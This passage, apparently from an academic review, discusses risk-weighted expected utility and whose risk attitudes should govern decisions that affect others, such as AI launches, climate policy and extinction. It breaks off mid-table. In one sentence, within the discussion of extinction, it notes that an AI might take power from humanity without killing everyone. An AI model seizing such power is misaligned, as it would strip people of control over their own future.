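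Buchak therefore thinks research ethics committees should ask whether some reasonable people would join a trial, rather than whether a hypothetical reasonable person would. Researchers should then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it. She thinks the usual standard keeps bold volunteers out of trials they have good reason to join, and may let cautious ones into trials they would refuse if researchers examined their preferences more carefully.

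She denies that a researcher is entitled to be more cautious on a volunteer's behalf than the volunteer would be, because removing the chance of a bad result also removes the chance of a good one. Medical expertise does not give the researcher's attitude to risk priority either, because evidence about a treatment's possible outcomes and their likelihood does not establish whether a person should want to take the gamble.

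Climate policy has to rely mostly on the default, because nobody can find out how people not yet born feel about risk. In Buchak's simple model, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for a future person, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Restricting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With the quite cautious risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, however, unrestricted emissions are worth about −764 and restricted emissions about −248, so restriction is much better. Buchak concludes that policy should assume future people would want the restrictions, although weighing their preferences against those of people alive now requires a further rule for groups.

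A similar default for AI would be very restrictive when the gains from a release are modest. A developer could depart from it only by finding out that the people at risk are willing to accept more risk than the default assumes.

### Whose attitude to follow

Buchak's rule is one of several possible views. Thoma sets out three, assuming that the decision-maker and the person affected agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome is. On a permissive view, the decision-maker may use any rational attitude to risk, including their own. On a required view, there is one correct attitude for choices on behalf of others, whatever the people affected think. On a deferential view, the decision-maker must follow the attitude of the person affected, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

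In the illustration above, a launch with a 25% chance of death offers 45 expected years, compared with 40 without it, but someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would value it at only about 34. A permissive view allows a risk-neutral developer to launch and a cautious one to hold back. A required view gives everybody the same answer, which is to launch if the required attitude is neutral and to hold back if it is this cautious. On a deferential view, the answer depends on the attitude of the person whose life is at stake. Buchak's rule is deferential when the decision-maker knows that person's attitude and required when they do not.

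Economists often apply a required view without saying so. In health economics, they commonly ask people how much they value different states of health when no risk is involved, then maximize the expected total of those values. This treats cautious and bold patients alike, as though both were neutral about risk.

The philosopher Luc Bovens defends the permissive view by pointing out that people feel responsible for what happens to others on their watch. He thinks this can make it reasonable to choose more cautiously for someone than that person would. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude really belongs to the decision-maker, it is hard to see why they may be more cautious but not bolder. Observed behaviour does not settle the matter. She cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), in which people's choices for others had little connection with their predictions of what those others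 would choose. People choosing for someone else are also more cautious in some settings and bolder in others.

### The argument from medicine

Medicine offers the most developed case for deference. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, starts from the widely held view that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad a state of health would be. One reason is autonomy. Following the values of patients who cannot choose for themselves still respects their right to decide, and the law gives weight to advance directives even when they seem unwise. The other reason is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. On some theories, well-being consists in getting what one prefers, while on others a patient's preferences are good evidence of what will benefit them.

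Makins argues that both reasons extend to risk. Patients have preferences about gambles as well as outcomes, so a doctor who accepts the patient's view of every outcome but uses her own attitude to risk may give a treatment the patient would have refused.

But a doctor does not have to copy every part of how a patient decides. Some patients agonize over choices and others decide by instinct, and nobody expects the doctor to do the same. Thoma makes a similar point about a shopper who always takes the left one of two identical lettuces. Someone buying for this shopper would not be disrespectful in taking the right one.

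Whether a risk attitude is more like a value or this habit depends on what a risk attitude is. On Buchak's theory, it concerns how a person pursues their ends, not what the ends are. So if a doctor gambles on behalf of a cautious patient and the gamble succeeds, the patient has everything they wanted. Thoma concludes that deference is easier to defend if people care about the chances themselves, because the patient would then have lost something they valued even when the treatment worked.

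Buchak's paper on HIV trials makes the stronger claim that nobody can say which gamble is in a person's interests without knowing that person's attitude to risk. But Thoma reports that Buchak, in later work with Jacob Nebel, holds that when reasonable attitudes favour different gambles, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for the person, whatever their own attitude. This weakens the argument from beneficence, so the case for deference depends more on respect. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, therefore thinks that deference makes most sense as part of the case against paternalism. A decision-maker who overrides someone's attitude to risk replaces that person's judgement about their own good with the decision-maker's. Mogensen thinks this is harder to justify if the decision-maker admits that both attitudes are equally reasonable.

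Makins adds a refinement for people who dislike their own attitudes to risk. A patient might always play safe but wish they could take more chances, or habitually gamble and regret it. It would be odd for a doctor to copy either attitude, so Makins wants doctors to follow the attitude that the patient endorses on reflection. This is sensible, but it makes the doctor's task harder, because a patient's past behaviour may be evidence of an attitude they would like to lose.

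### From a patient to a public

Some of this reasoning applies to a whole population as well as to one patient. A government deciding for its citizens should presumably care about their good, and if being exposed to a gamble they dislike is bad for them, it is bad whether the gamble involves a drug or a technology.

In one respect, the case for heeding attitudes to risk is even stronger for a catastrophe that would kill everyone than for a medical treatment. A researcher with thousands of HIV patients can predict fairly well how many a risky treatment will harm, and might prefer a safer one because it gives better results on average. Buchak replies that no patient experiences the average result. With a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the decision-maker has no predictable average either, because everyone faces the same gamble and good and bad results cannot balance out across the population.

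The argument from autonomy applies less well to the release of a dangerous AI. A patient who thinks the doctor has misjudged their attitude to risk can usually refuse the treatment, and volunteers for the HIV trials still decide whether to take part, but nobody can opt out of the release. Thoma also distinguishes a proxy, who makes a choice that would ordinarily be the patient's, from a policy-maker, whose choices were never up to any one citizen. No individual had the authority to approve or forbid a release, so a government that ignores a citizen's attitude has not taken a personal decision away from them.

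In politics, the usual substitute for autonomy is liberal neutrality, the idea that the state should not favour one view of the good life over another. This may be a reason not to impose a developer's attitude to risk on everybody. But while a doctor can treat one patient's shoulder with heat and another's with ice to suit their attitudes, a government has to make one decision for everybody. Whether or not it releases the technology, its decision will suit some attitudes better than others.

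A public's attitudes are also much harder to know. Buchak considers attributing to a stranger the typical attitude of people of the same age, nationality or class, and is unsure whether this is justified. If a sizeable cautious minority is enough to rule out doing so, as her earlier paper suggests, a survey in which 60% of people would accept a gamble would not justify taking it for a stranger from the same population. The decision-maker would have to return to the default, so for most public decisions a rule of deferring to people's attitudes would in effect require being very cautious.

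In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) also cares about justifying risks to each person, but he reaches a less cautious result. He imagines pollution that gives each of a million people a 1-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer. If they are all in the same position and each can expect to gain overall, he does not see how any of them could reasonably refuse, since they would be preferring what they expect to make their own lives worse. Defenders of REU would reject this step, because a cautious person can reasonably turn down a gamble with a positive expected value. In practice the disagreement may be small. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the cancer risk counts double, so a person has grounds to refuse only if the expected benefits are less than about twice the expected harm.

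People who expect to lose from a project pose a larger difficulty. Morgan-Knapp supposes that gas drilling near his home would expose him to risks and bring him little benefit, which seems to give him a reasonable objection. But if everyone in his position could stop a project, there might be no large-scale energy extraction, and he would be worse off than with the drilling. A patient who refuses an operation does not face this problem, because the refusal stops only their own operation.

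### Is it rational to weight chances?

Expected utility theorists have a more basic objection. They think people who weight chances as Buchak describes are making a mistake. The standard test case is the Allais paradox, which Mogensen presents as a lottery with 100 tickets. Option A pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Option B pays $1 million on every ticket. People tend to choose B. If tickets 1 to 89 instead pay nothing under either option, A becomes option C, a 10% chance of $5 million, and B becomes option D, an 11% chance of $1 million. People then tend to choose C.

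The first 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. According to the sure-thing principle, they should therefore not affect either choice, and nobody who maximizes expected utility over the sums of money can prefer both B to A and C to D. REU allows both preferences. For example, if $5 million is worth one and a half times as much as $1 million to someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*², they rate A at 0.985 and B at 1, but C at 0.015 and D at 0.012.

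This freedom can lead people to refuse free information. Suppose the same person is about to choose B when someone offers to reveal, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, A and B pay the same. If it is not, A gives a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, which the person now rates at 1.24, and B gives a certain $1 million, rated at 1, so they will choose A. Accepting the information is therefore equivalent to choosing A, which they currently rate below B, so they would rather not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists refusing free information among the main worries about such theories, along with inconsistency over time, which is the most widely discussed. For someone deciding whether to launch an AI, the free information could be the result of a safety test.

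Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, report Buchak's defence that free information may carry a risk of misleading people. In the lottery, someone holding ticket 100 would learn that it was not among the first 89, switch to A and get nothing. Defenders can also point out that REU never recommends a plainly inferior gamble. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that improving any possible outcome makes a gamble better, as long as *r* always rises with probability.

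Deferring to people's caution may be justified even if Buchak loses this dispute. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives three ways to respond to the paradox: abandon expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the theory permits them. For example, one might redescribe getting nothing as worse for someone who turned down a certain million, because they would regret the choice. On that account, caution is part of what people value, so a decision-maker who defers to their values will respect it.

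The case for deferring to these preferences is in doubt only if they are mistakes. Even then, people generally have the right to make medical choices for themselves that others consider irrational, but Makins notes that a further argument is needed to show that someone choosing on their behalf should make such choices too.

### Do other people's attitudes matter at all?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept for the sake of argument that cautious and bold attitudes to risk can both be rational, but see little reason to follow anyone else's. If a risk attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, they think other people have no obligation to follow it, except perhaps a legal proxy or an elected representative. If it helps determine a person's interests, respecting it leads to conflicts between plausible principles once a decision affects more than one person, which is a problem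 of how to combine their attitudes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also offer a rival explanation of the cases that seem to support caution. In an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, a lead hiker must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather for the sake of a view. She cannot consult the people roped to her, but she knows a few of them are cautious enough to prefer going down. Many people would say she should turn back. Pettigrew explains this by a duty to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious ones. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to say she should avoid a significant risk of harming people without their consent.

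The same explanation fits Buchak's examples of the sore shoulder and the broken seat belts, since heat and driving could both cause injury. To separate the two explanations, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe someone who gives a raffle ticket as a present instead of its value in cash. The ticket can do no harm, and hardly anyone thinks giving it is wrong, even though the recipient might be very cautious.

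A defender of the default could partly answer this with Buchak's observation that attitudes to risk make little difference to gambles that people repeat many times, because the results tend towards the average. A raffle ticket is one of many small gambles in a life, so even a very cautious person has little reason to mind it. This would not justify putting a friend's savings into a raffle without asking, but the explanation based on harm also implies that this is wrong, because the friend could lose money.

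Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that a duty to avoid risks of unconsented harm explains the intuitions better, not that there is such a duty. If they are right, an elected government may still have reason to consider its citizens' attitudes, but a private developer has much less reason to. A dangerous release would be no easier to defend, though, because a developer who could disregard people's attitudes to risk would still have to answer the complaint that they never agreed to it.

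### How cautious is reasonable?

The default also needs a standard for "reasonable". Buchak distinguishes reasonable attitudes from merely consistent ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a road accident may be consistent, but gives far too little weight to everything that could go well. She admits that nobody can draw a precise line, but points out that the same is true of beliefs and values, where we can still recognize clear cases.

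This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. People can usually avoid borderline cases when they judge beliefs, but a decision-maker who follows the default must adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, which is borderline by definition.

Buchak suggests, in what she calls a very speculative estimate, that a reasonable person could care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. Mogensen shows that this means *r*(0.5) = 1/6, so the better half gets 1/6 of the weight and the worse half gets 5/6. The figure roughly matches an earlier study in which people gave about five times as much weight to the worst-off when distributing medical benefits. But that study measured views about fairness between people, and Buchak notes that most of the subjects were less cautious about risk than this.

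For each standard, the table gives the highest acceptable chance of death in the launch illustration for someone who would otherwise live 40 more years. It assumes that *r* is a power of *p*.

| Weight of the worse half of outcomes relative to the better half | Success gives 60 years | Success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (risk-neutral) | 33% | 97% |
| 3 times (*r*(*p*) = *p*²) | 18% | 83% |
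| 5 times (Buchak's suggested limit) | 15% | 75% |
| 10 times | 11% | 64% |

For the smaller gain, raising the standard from five times to ten lowers the limit by only about four percentage points. The size of the promised benefit affects the limit far more. Someone as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable would still accept a 75% chance of death for 1,400 years of life, if they valued every year equally and cared about nothing else. Most people would surely refuse, and this much caution alone cannot explain why.

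## Combining many people's risk attitudes, including those of future people

Following one patient's attitude to risk is simpler than following the attitudes of millions of people who disagree. A government deciding on an AI release would need a rule for combining their attitudes into a single decision. The possible rules lead to quite different decisions, and they work worst for people who have not been born.

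### Rules for a divided population

Under majority choice, each person judges the gamble by their own attitude to risk, and the option most people prefer wins. The philosopher Tobey Scharding instead proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks that fall within it. Scharding is a contractualist, someone who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and argues that people could reasonably reject a risk limit that ignores how much their attitudes vary.

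Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, also suggests an average, but gives more weight to people who are more risk-avoidant. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the risk functions of everyone affected, the group's risk function is λ₁*r*₁ + … + λₙ*r*ₙ, where the weights λ add up to 1. Pettigrew does not say how much more weight risk-avoidant people should get.

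A planner could also calculate each person's REU using that person's own risk function, then add up the results. Or the planner could let the most risk-avoidant person decide, which is the closest group equivalent to Buchak's cautious default.

To compare these rules, suppose that 60% of people are risk-neutral and 40% have the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². As in the earlier illustration, a launch would either extend everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 60 or kill everyone at once. The table gives the highest chance of death at which each rule would allow the launch.

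| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|
| Majority choice | 33% |
| Average risk function | 26% |
| Sum of everyone's REU | 26% |
| Average, with double weight for each risk-avoidant person | 23% |
| Most risk-avoidant person decides | 18% |

Majority choice ignores how cautious the minority is, and a small change in opinion can change its result sharply. If the cautious group grew from 49% of the population to 51%, the majority's limit would drop from 33% to 18%, while the average would stay at about 24%. But the average may suit nobody. In the table, it allows a launch with a 25% chance of death, which 40% of people would refuse, and forbids one with a 30% chance, which 60% would accept.

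### Three cases

Pettigrew tests rules like these in the blog post *What we together risk*. He and a friend, Alex, were climbing a mountain on the Isle of Skye when mist and heavy rain came in. They agreed about how likely each outcome was and how good or bad it would be, but Pettigrew wanted to go down and Alex wanted to go on. They talked it over and turned back. Pettigrew thinks that if Alex had been forced to choose for both of them, Alex should have chosen to go down, and he says he would think the same if Alex had been the cautious one.

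That suggests the more cautious person should prevail, but another case from Pettigrew's life suggests they need not. He once had to choose between a fellowship in Bristol, which he knew he would enjoy, and one in Paris, which might turn out better or somewhat worse. His partner, who would move with him, preferred to risk Paris, while Pettigrew was again the more cautious. Pettigrew thinks his partner could permissibly have chosen either city for both of them.

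He suggests that the cases differ because the climb could have harmed someone, whereas the worst that could happen in Paris was a less enjoyable life than in Bristol. This distinction only works if "harm" means falling below some fixed level of well-being. Otherwise, a disappointing year in Paris would be a harm too.

Pettigrew rejects the explanation that exposing people to possible harm requires their consent. He imagines a community of five million people deciding whether to replace their coal plants with nuclear ones. Everyone agrees about the chance of an accident and how bad it would be, but four and a half million want the nuclear plants, and half a million, who are more cautious, prefer coal. Pettigrew thinks it is permissible for the community to build the nuclear plants. If consent were required, the minority's lack of consent would have to stop mattering because enough other people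 were in favour, and he cannot think of another case in which that happens.

The nuclear case is less decisive than he suggests. He states the consent requirement for choices in which at least one alternative carries no possibility of harm, but coal power can also cause harm. The case also counts against giving each person a veto, but not against requiring collective consent.

Pettigrew's judgements are consistent with giving cautious people extra weight. In the eight-hiker version of the climbing case, three hikers want to turn back, and he thinks the leader should do so. If each cautious hiker had *w* votes, the three would outvote the other five if *w* was above about 1.7. In the nuclear case, the cautious tenth of the population would lose if *w* was below 9. Any value between these fits both cases, so they give a regulator little guidance on how much extra weight to use.

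Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that the extra weight has no principled basis, because it makes complaints about too much risk count for more than complaints about too little. They mention two rules that are more even-handed. One averages all reasonable attitudes. The other ranks one option above another only if it ranks higher on every reasonable attitude, which leaves many choices unsettled. They also describe a patient who agrees to a risky procedure that is beneficial in expectation, but whose attitude to risk the doctor does not know. Most people would presumably let the doctor go ahead, but a rule that favours caution seems to forbid it, since the patient might be cautious. Pettigrew could reply that agreeing to the procedure is itself evidence that the patient is willing to take the risk.

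Pettigrew can say this because his rule takes account of uncertain evidence, whereas only knowledge can override Buchak's default. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger would refuse a gamble, her rule would still forbid taking it for them. Pettigrew thinks even that one-in-a-million person could not fault a decision-maker who relied on such strong evidence. He would consider all the attitudes the stranger might have, weight them by their likelihood, and then lean towards the cautious ones. This makes surveys much more useful, because finding a few cautious people would make the decision somewhat more cautious without settling it.

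### Adding up prospects or outcomes

A planner who has everyone's risk functions must still decide whether to apply them to each person's well-being or to the total. Suppose Ann and Bob both have *r*(*p*) = *p*², and a coin toss decides which of them gains one unit of well-being. Each has a 50% chance of gaining 1, so each person's REU is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, and the two add up to 0.5. But the total gain is certain to be 1, so the REU of the total is 1.

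Now suppose the coin decides whether both of them gain or neither does. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so their REUs still add up to 0.5. The total is now either 2 or 0, and its REU is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5.

| What the coin decides | Sum of individual REUs | REU of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which person gains | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether both gain or neither does | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order of the calculation matters unless people are risk-neutral. If Ann and Bob were, all four numbers would be 1. Adding up individual REUs means judging a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Taking the REU of the total means judging it ex post, by how people fare together in each possible outcome.

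Mogensen gives a case in which the two methods disagree. Two people, again with *r*(*p*) = *p*², can each receive 5 for certain, or they can toss a coin, with the winner receiving 11 and the loser 0. The coin toss is worth 2.75 to each person, so the sum of individual REUs favours the certain option by 10 to 5.5. But the total is certain to be 11 with the coin toss and 10 without it, so the other method favours the coin toss. Many people would choose the certain option anyway because it is fairer, so the example does not show that either method is wrong.

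### When everyone prefers the worse policy

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl found in 2020 that we cannot avoid this conflict by caring less about fairness. According to the summary of his result in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), anyone choosing for people with different attitudes to risk must sometimes reject either an option that everyone prefers or one that is sure to turn out better.

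To see why, take any two prospects that Ann and Bob rank differently. One policy gives each of them the prospect they prefer. Another swaps the prospects and gives each person a small bonus. If the bonus is small enough, both Ann and Bob prefer the first policy. Yet whatever happens, the second policy provides the same benefits as the first, with the recipients swapped and the bonuses added. A planner therefore cannot both respect unanimous preferences, which requires choosing the first policy, and judge the results impartially, which requires choosing the second.

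In Pettigrew's example, a coin toss yields 12 on heads and −8 on tails. Ann is risk-neutral and values it at 2. Bob is slightly cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.4, and values it at about −0.4.

| Policy | Ann gets | Bob gets | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The coin toss | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| B | 1 | The coin toss | 13 | −7 |

Ann prefers A, because 2 is more than 1. Bob also prefers A, because 0 is more than −0.4. But B gives the larger total however the coin lands.

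Pettigrew would choose B. He points out that expected utility theory would too, if the aim is the largest total, so overriding Ann and Bob is not a fault specific to REU. A similar conflict can arise when people differ about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a society can respect unanimous preferences both ex ante and ex post under risk, where probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty. Advanced AI is a clear case of uncertainty because nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger, so a planner choosing for a public that disagreed about the probabilities could face this conflict even if everyone maximized expected utility. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that concern for equality also forces a choice between the usual standards of rationality and respect for unanimous preferences.

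With REU, a version of the conflict appears even when everyone has the same attitude. In the Allais lottery, a person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² preferred B, the certain million, to A, and preferred C, the 10% chance of five million, to D. If one such person gets B and another gets C, both prefer this to getting A and D. But every ticket pays out the same two prizes under either policy, and the policies differ only in who gets which prize. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that a planner could justify making a third person worse off to bring about the policy both prefer. They conclude that people's preferences about risk probably do not show what is in their interest.

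Mogensen thinks a planner who claims to respect people's attitudes has to choose the policy they both prefer. Pettigrew disagrees in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. As Mogensen presents the reply, evidence and morality may already settle the probabilities and the value of each outcome, so the planner only has to justify the choice of risk function to other people. But the two Allais policies have the same REU of the total under every risk function, so consulting the pair about their attitudes would make no difference. It is hard to see how a planner who chose the policy both dislike would have respected them.

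Mogensen's position has a drawback. If only results matter, nobody has a reason to favour one Allais policy over the other, so a planner who does must care about something else, such as respect for persons. Pietro Cibinel argues that this approach has problems too. He says that theories that look beyond welfare either fail to respect its value in at least one important way or give some people's welfare priority over others' because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk.

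### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

Much of this conflict disappears if everyone faces the same gamble. Ann and Bob could trade places because a policy could give the coin toss to only one of them. If a launch would either benefit everyone equally or kill everyone, trading places would change nothing.

In that case, the sum of everyone's REUs also equals the REU of the total calculated with the average risk function. Each person's REU is a sum of improvements multiplied by that person's *r*, so when the improvements are the same for everyone, adding up the REUs is the same as averaging the risk functions. This is why two rows of the first table both show 26%. A planner also has a good reason to use the plain average for a shared catastrophe, because it follows from each person's own assessment of the gamble. Giving cautious people extra weight would need a separate justification.

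The two methods still give different answers about how much worse a shared catastrophe is than scattered deaths. Suppose a million people with *r*(*p*) = *p*² each have a 1% chance of dying. If their risks are independent, about 10,000 of them will die. That total is nearly certain, so the REU of the total falls by only about 1%. If instead there is a 1% chance that they all die together, the REU of the total falls by about 2%. The sum of individual REUs falls by about 2% in both cases, because each person's chance of dying is the same.

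A planner who looks at totals therefore has a reason to treat a 1% chance of extinction as about twice as bad as the certain loss of 1% of the population, although the two are equally bad in Jones's model. A planner who defers to each person separately has no such reason, unless people care about humanity's survival as well as their own. Deferring to individuals makes the planner more cautious about ordinary accidents but gives no special protection against extinction, which worries critics of AI most.

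Real people would face different gambles. A successful launch would benefit some more than others, and a young person usually has more years to lose than an old one. The two methods still agree if everyone has the same risk function and the same outcomes are best and worst for everyone. If people's risk functions differ, adding up REUs gives more influence to those with more at stake. That seems reasonable, but the planner must then know what each group could gain or lose as well as how cautious it is.

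### Caution as a reason for extinction

In the cases discussed so far, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. Pettigrew considers the whole future of humanity, which could turn out worse than that. He is responding to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and improve the lives people lead in it. His simple model has four possible futures, which he measures in years of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

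| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to one that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Preventing extinction has far higher expected utility, because it adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life.

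For a donor with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the order reverses. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its weight is only (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future's weight rises to about 1 in 6.7 million, nearly five times as much. Making a long future more likely makes both futures more likely, and for this donor the added chance of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness. This donor is not unusually timid. Someone with this risk function would swap a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird for a certainty of seeing 36, and *r*(*p*) = *p*² is even more cautious.

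Pettigrew argues that the donor should use the combined risk attitude of the people the choice affects rather than their own, with extra weight for cautious people. Evidence suggests that most people are cautious, and he expects this to continue. If so, even a bold donor might have to favour extinction.

Pettigrew does not recommend this. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and he hopes the paper will not change where anyone gives money. Many readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, such as the assumption that only total pleasure and pain matter.

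Raising the chance of extinction from 1% to one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, does not change this result. But the same donor would support survival if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about two and a half times as good, or if the miserable future were ten times less likely than Pettigrew assumes. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, so the model cannot show which charity a cautious person should support.

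Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that extinction is a poor way to avoid misery. Someone worried about a miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, one that makes a good future more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity could die out peacefully, since most people want children. The realistic ways of hastening extinction include war and a rush to advanced AI, and either could make a miserable future more likely. For example, an AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

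Even if the argument fails, it shows that caution does not always favour the same policy. For a living person deciding whether to accept an AI launch, caution counts against launching because the outcome to avoid is death. In Pettigrew's model, caution favours extinction, which is comparatively safe, over the gamble of a long future. A planner who learns that the public is cautious must therefore still decide which outcomes count, and for whom, before knowing what to do.

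### People who may never exist

A planner can defer to future people only if those people have prospects. Mogensen argues that someone who would exist in only some outcomes has no REU, because the formula requires a level of welfare for each outcome and the person has none in outcomes where they never exist. Mogensen rejects some philosophers' view that their welfare in those outcomes is zero, finding it incredible that nonexistent people have any amount of welfare, any more than they have a height or weight.

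A planner can still calculate the REU of total welfare when it is uncertain who will exist, by adding up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome. Pettigrew uses this method, but Mogensen thinks it fails to respect people's attitudes to risk even when everyone is certain to exist. Summing individual REUs does respect those attitudes, but the sum is undefined when someone might not exist. With ordinary expected utility, a planner could use the total instead, because both methods give the same answer when everyone is certain to exist.

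Mogensen considers a way to repair the sum. For each possible population, the planner assumes it exists and adds up its members' REUs, then calculates the REU of those sums. Mogensen tests this on an example from Timothy Luke Williamson with three equally likely states, in which everyone has *r*(*p*) = *p*². A dash means that the person never exists.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 under gamble G | State 3 under gamble H |
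|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Gamble H differs from G only by adding Csaba, with a life worth living, in state 3. Under G, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so the REU is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.7. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the planner first calculates each person's REU across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so the REU of H is 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.6.

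The extra worthwhile life makes the gamble look much worse because the planner discounts the uncertain gains in states 2 and 3 twice, once for each person and again for the population. No one's attitude to risk could justify that. Mogensen knows of no other rule that gives acceptable results here and still respects people's attitudes when their existence is certain.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different problem, which would remain even if nonexistent people had a welfare of zero. Our choices affect which people will exist (the non-identity problem), and so can also affect what attitudes to risk those people will have. Suppose someone can have a child in their turbulent twenties or their stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later one would be a different child, sure to have a satisfactory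 life, but would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, and the bold child's would favour having taken the gamble, so whichever choice the parent makes turns out to be wrong.

One might instead judge each option by the risk attitude of the child it would create. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with the example of a parent whose future child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, wherever they live. Growing up in a quiet suburb would make the child cautious, while growing up in a hectic city would be slightly less pleasant but make the child bold. The bold child would rate the gamble more highly, so under this rule the parent should move to the city, even though the chances are the same and every outcome is slightly worse.

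A technology that transformed society could cause the same difficulty on a much larger scale. If it made later generations bolder, a developer could cite their boldness as a reason for having taken the risk. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Pettigrew considers the possibility that people in a long and happy future would evolve to be less cautious. He answers that they would be the lucky ones, whom the gamble did not harm. If the people in the miserable future were cautious, he thinks their attitudes should count for even more.

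This approach is appealing, but it weights people's attitudes by how their lives turn out, so its conclusions depend largely on concern for victims. Pettigrew also suggests a more modest principle, that the planner should refuse a gamble if every population that might exist would refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold, and add that populations could all be cautious but to different degrees, which would raise the same puzzles again.

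### What remains of deference

These objections don't undermine deference to living people. Everyone alive when a developer launches a dangerous AI exists whether the launch succeeds or fails, so each has a well-defined REU even if the AI might cut their life short. If the danger might arrive within a few years, nearly everyone it could kill is already alive. A planner would still have to choose a rule for combining their attitudes. If everyone faces the same gamble, adding up their REUs gives the same limit as averaging their risk functions, but following the majority or giving cautious people extra weight can give different limits.

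Nuclear waste is at the other extreme. It stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so almost everyone it could harm is unborn, and a large decision about energy is likely to affect which of them are born. Different climate policies would also lead to different people being born, so no particular future person has prospects under all of them. This weakens Buchak's argument that future people would want strict limits on emissions.

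A government may still be cautious about the distant future. Mogensen allows that what happens to people who may never exist could belong to a more impersonal part of morality, in which their lives matter but nobody is owed a particular choice. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh likewise leave open that caution could be permissible, or even required, for reasons other than anyone's actual attitude to risk. But the government would then have to defend its level of caution as its own moral judgement. A survey could measure how much risk living people are willing to take with their descendants' future, but not which risks those descendants would take for themselves.

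## How attitudes to risk are measured

A planner who wants to follow living people's attitudes to risk first has to find out what those attitudes are, which researchers call elicitation. Researchers can ask people about themselves, offer them choices between gambles, or study the risks they already take. The right method depends partly on which of two quantities the planner wants to measure.

In its guide to patients' preferences, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC, 2015), a partnership between American regulators and the medical device industry, distinguishes a patient's maximum acceptable risk from their risk attitude. Maximum acceptable risk is the largest increase in a harm that the patient would accept for a given benefit. MDIC describes risk attitude as an attitude to uncertainty.

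The largest chance of death someone would accept for a longer life depends on both their attitude to risk and how much they want the longer life. That figure is enough to predict whether they would take the gamble, but a planner who wants to put the public's *r* into the REU formula needs to measure the risk attitude separately, which MDIC warns is often impractical.

### Choosing between lotteries

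Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a list of paired lotteries. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safer option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of the higher prize, and the chance rises by ten percentage points in each row until the higher prize is certain. Afterwards, the experimenters picked one row at random and paid out the lottery the participant had chosen in that row.

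| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
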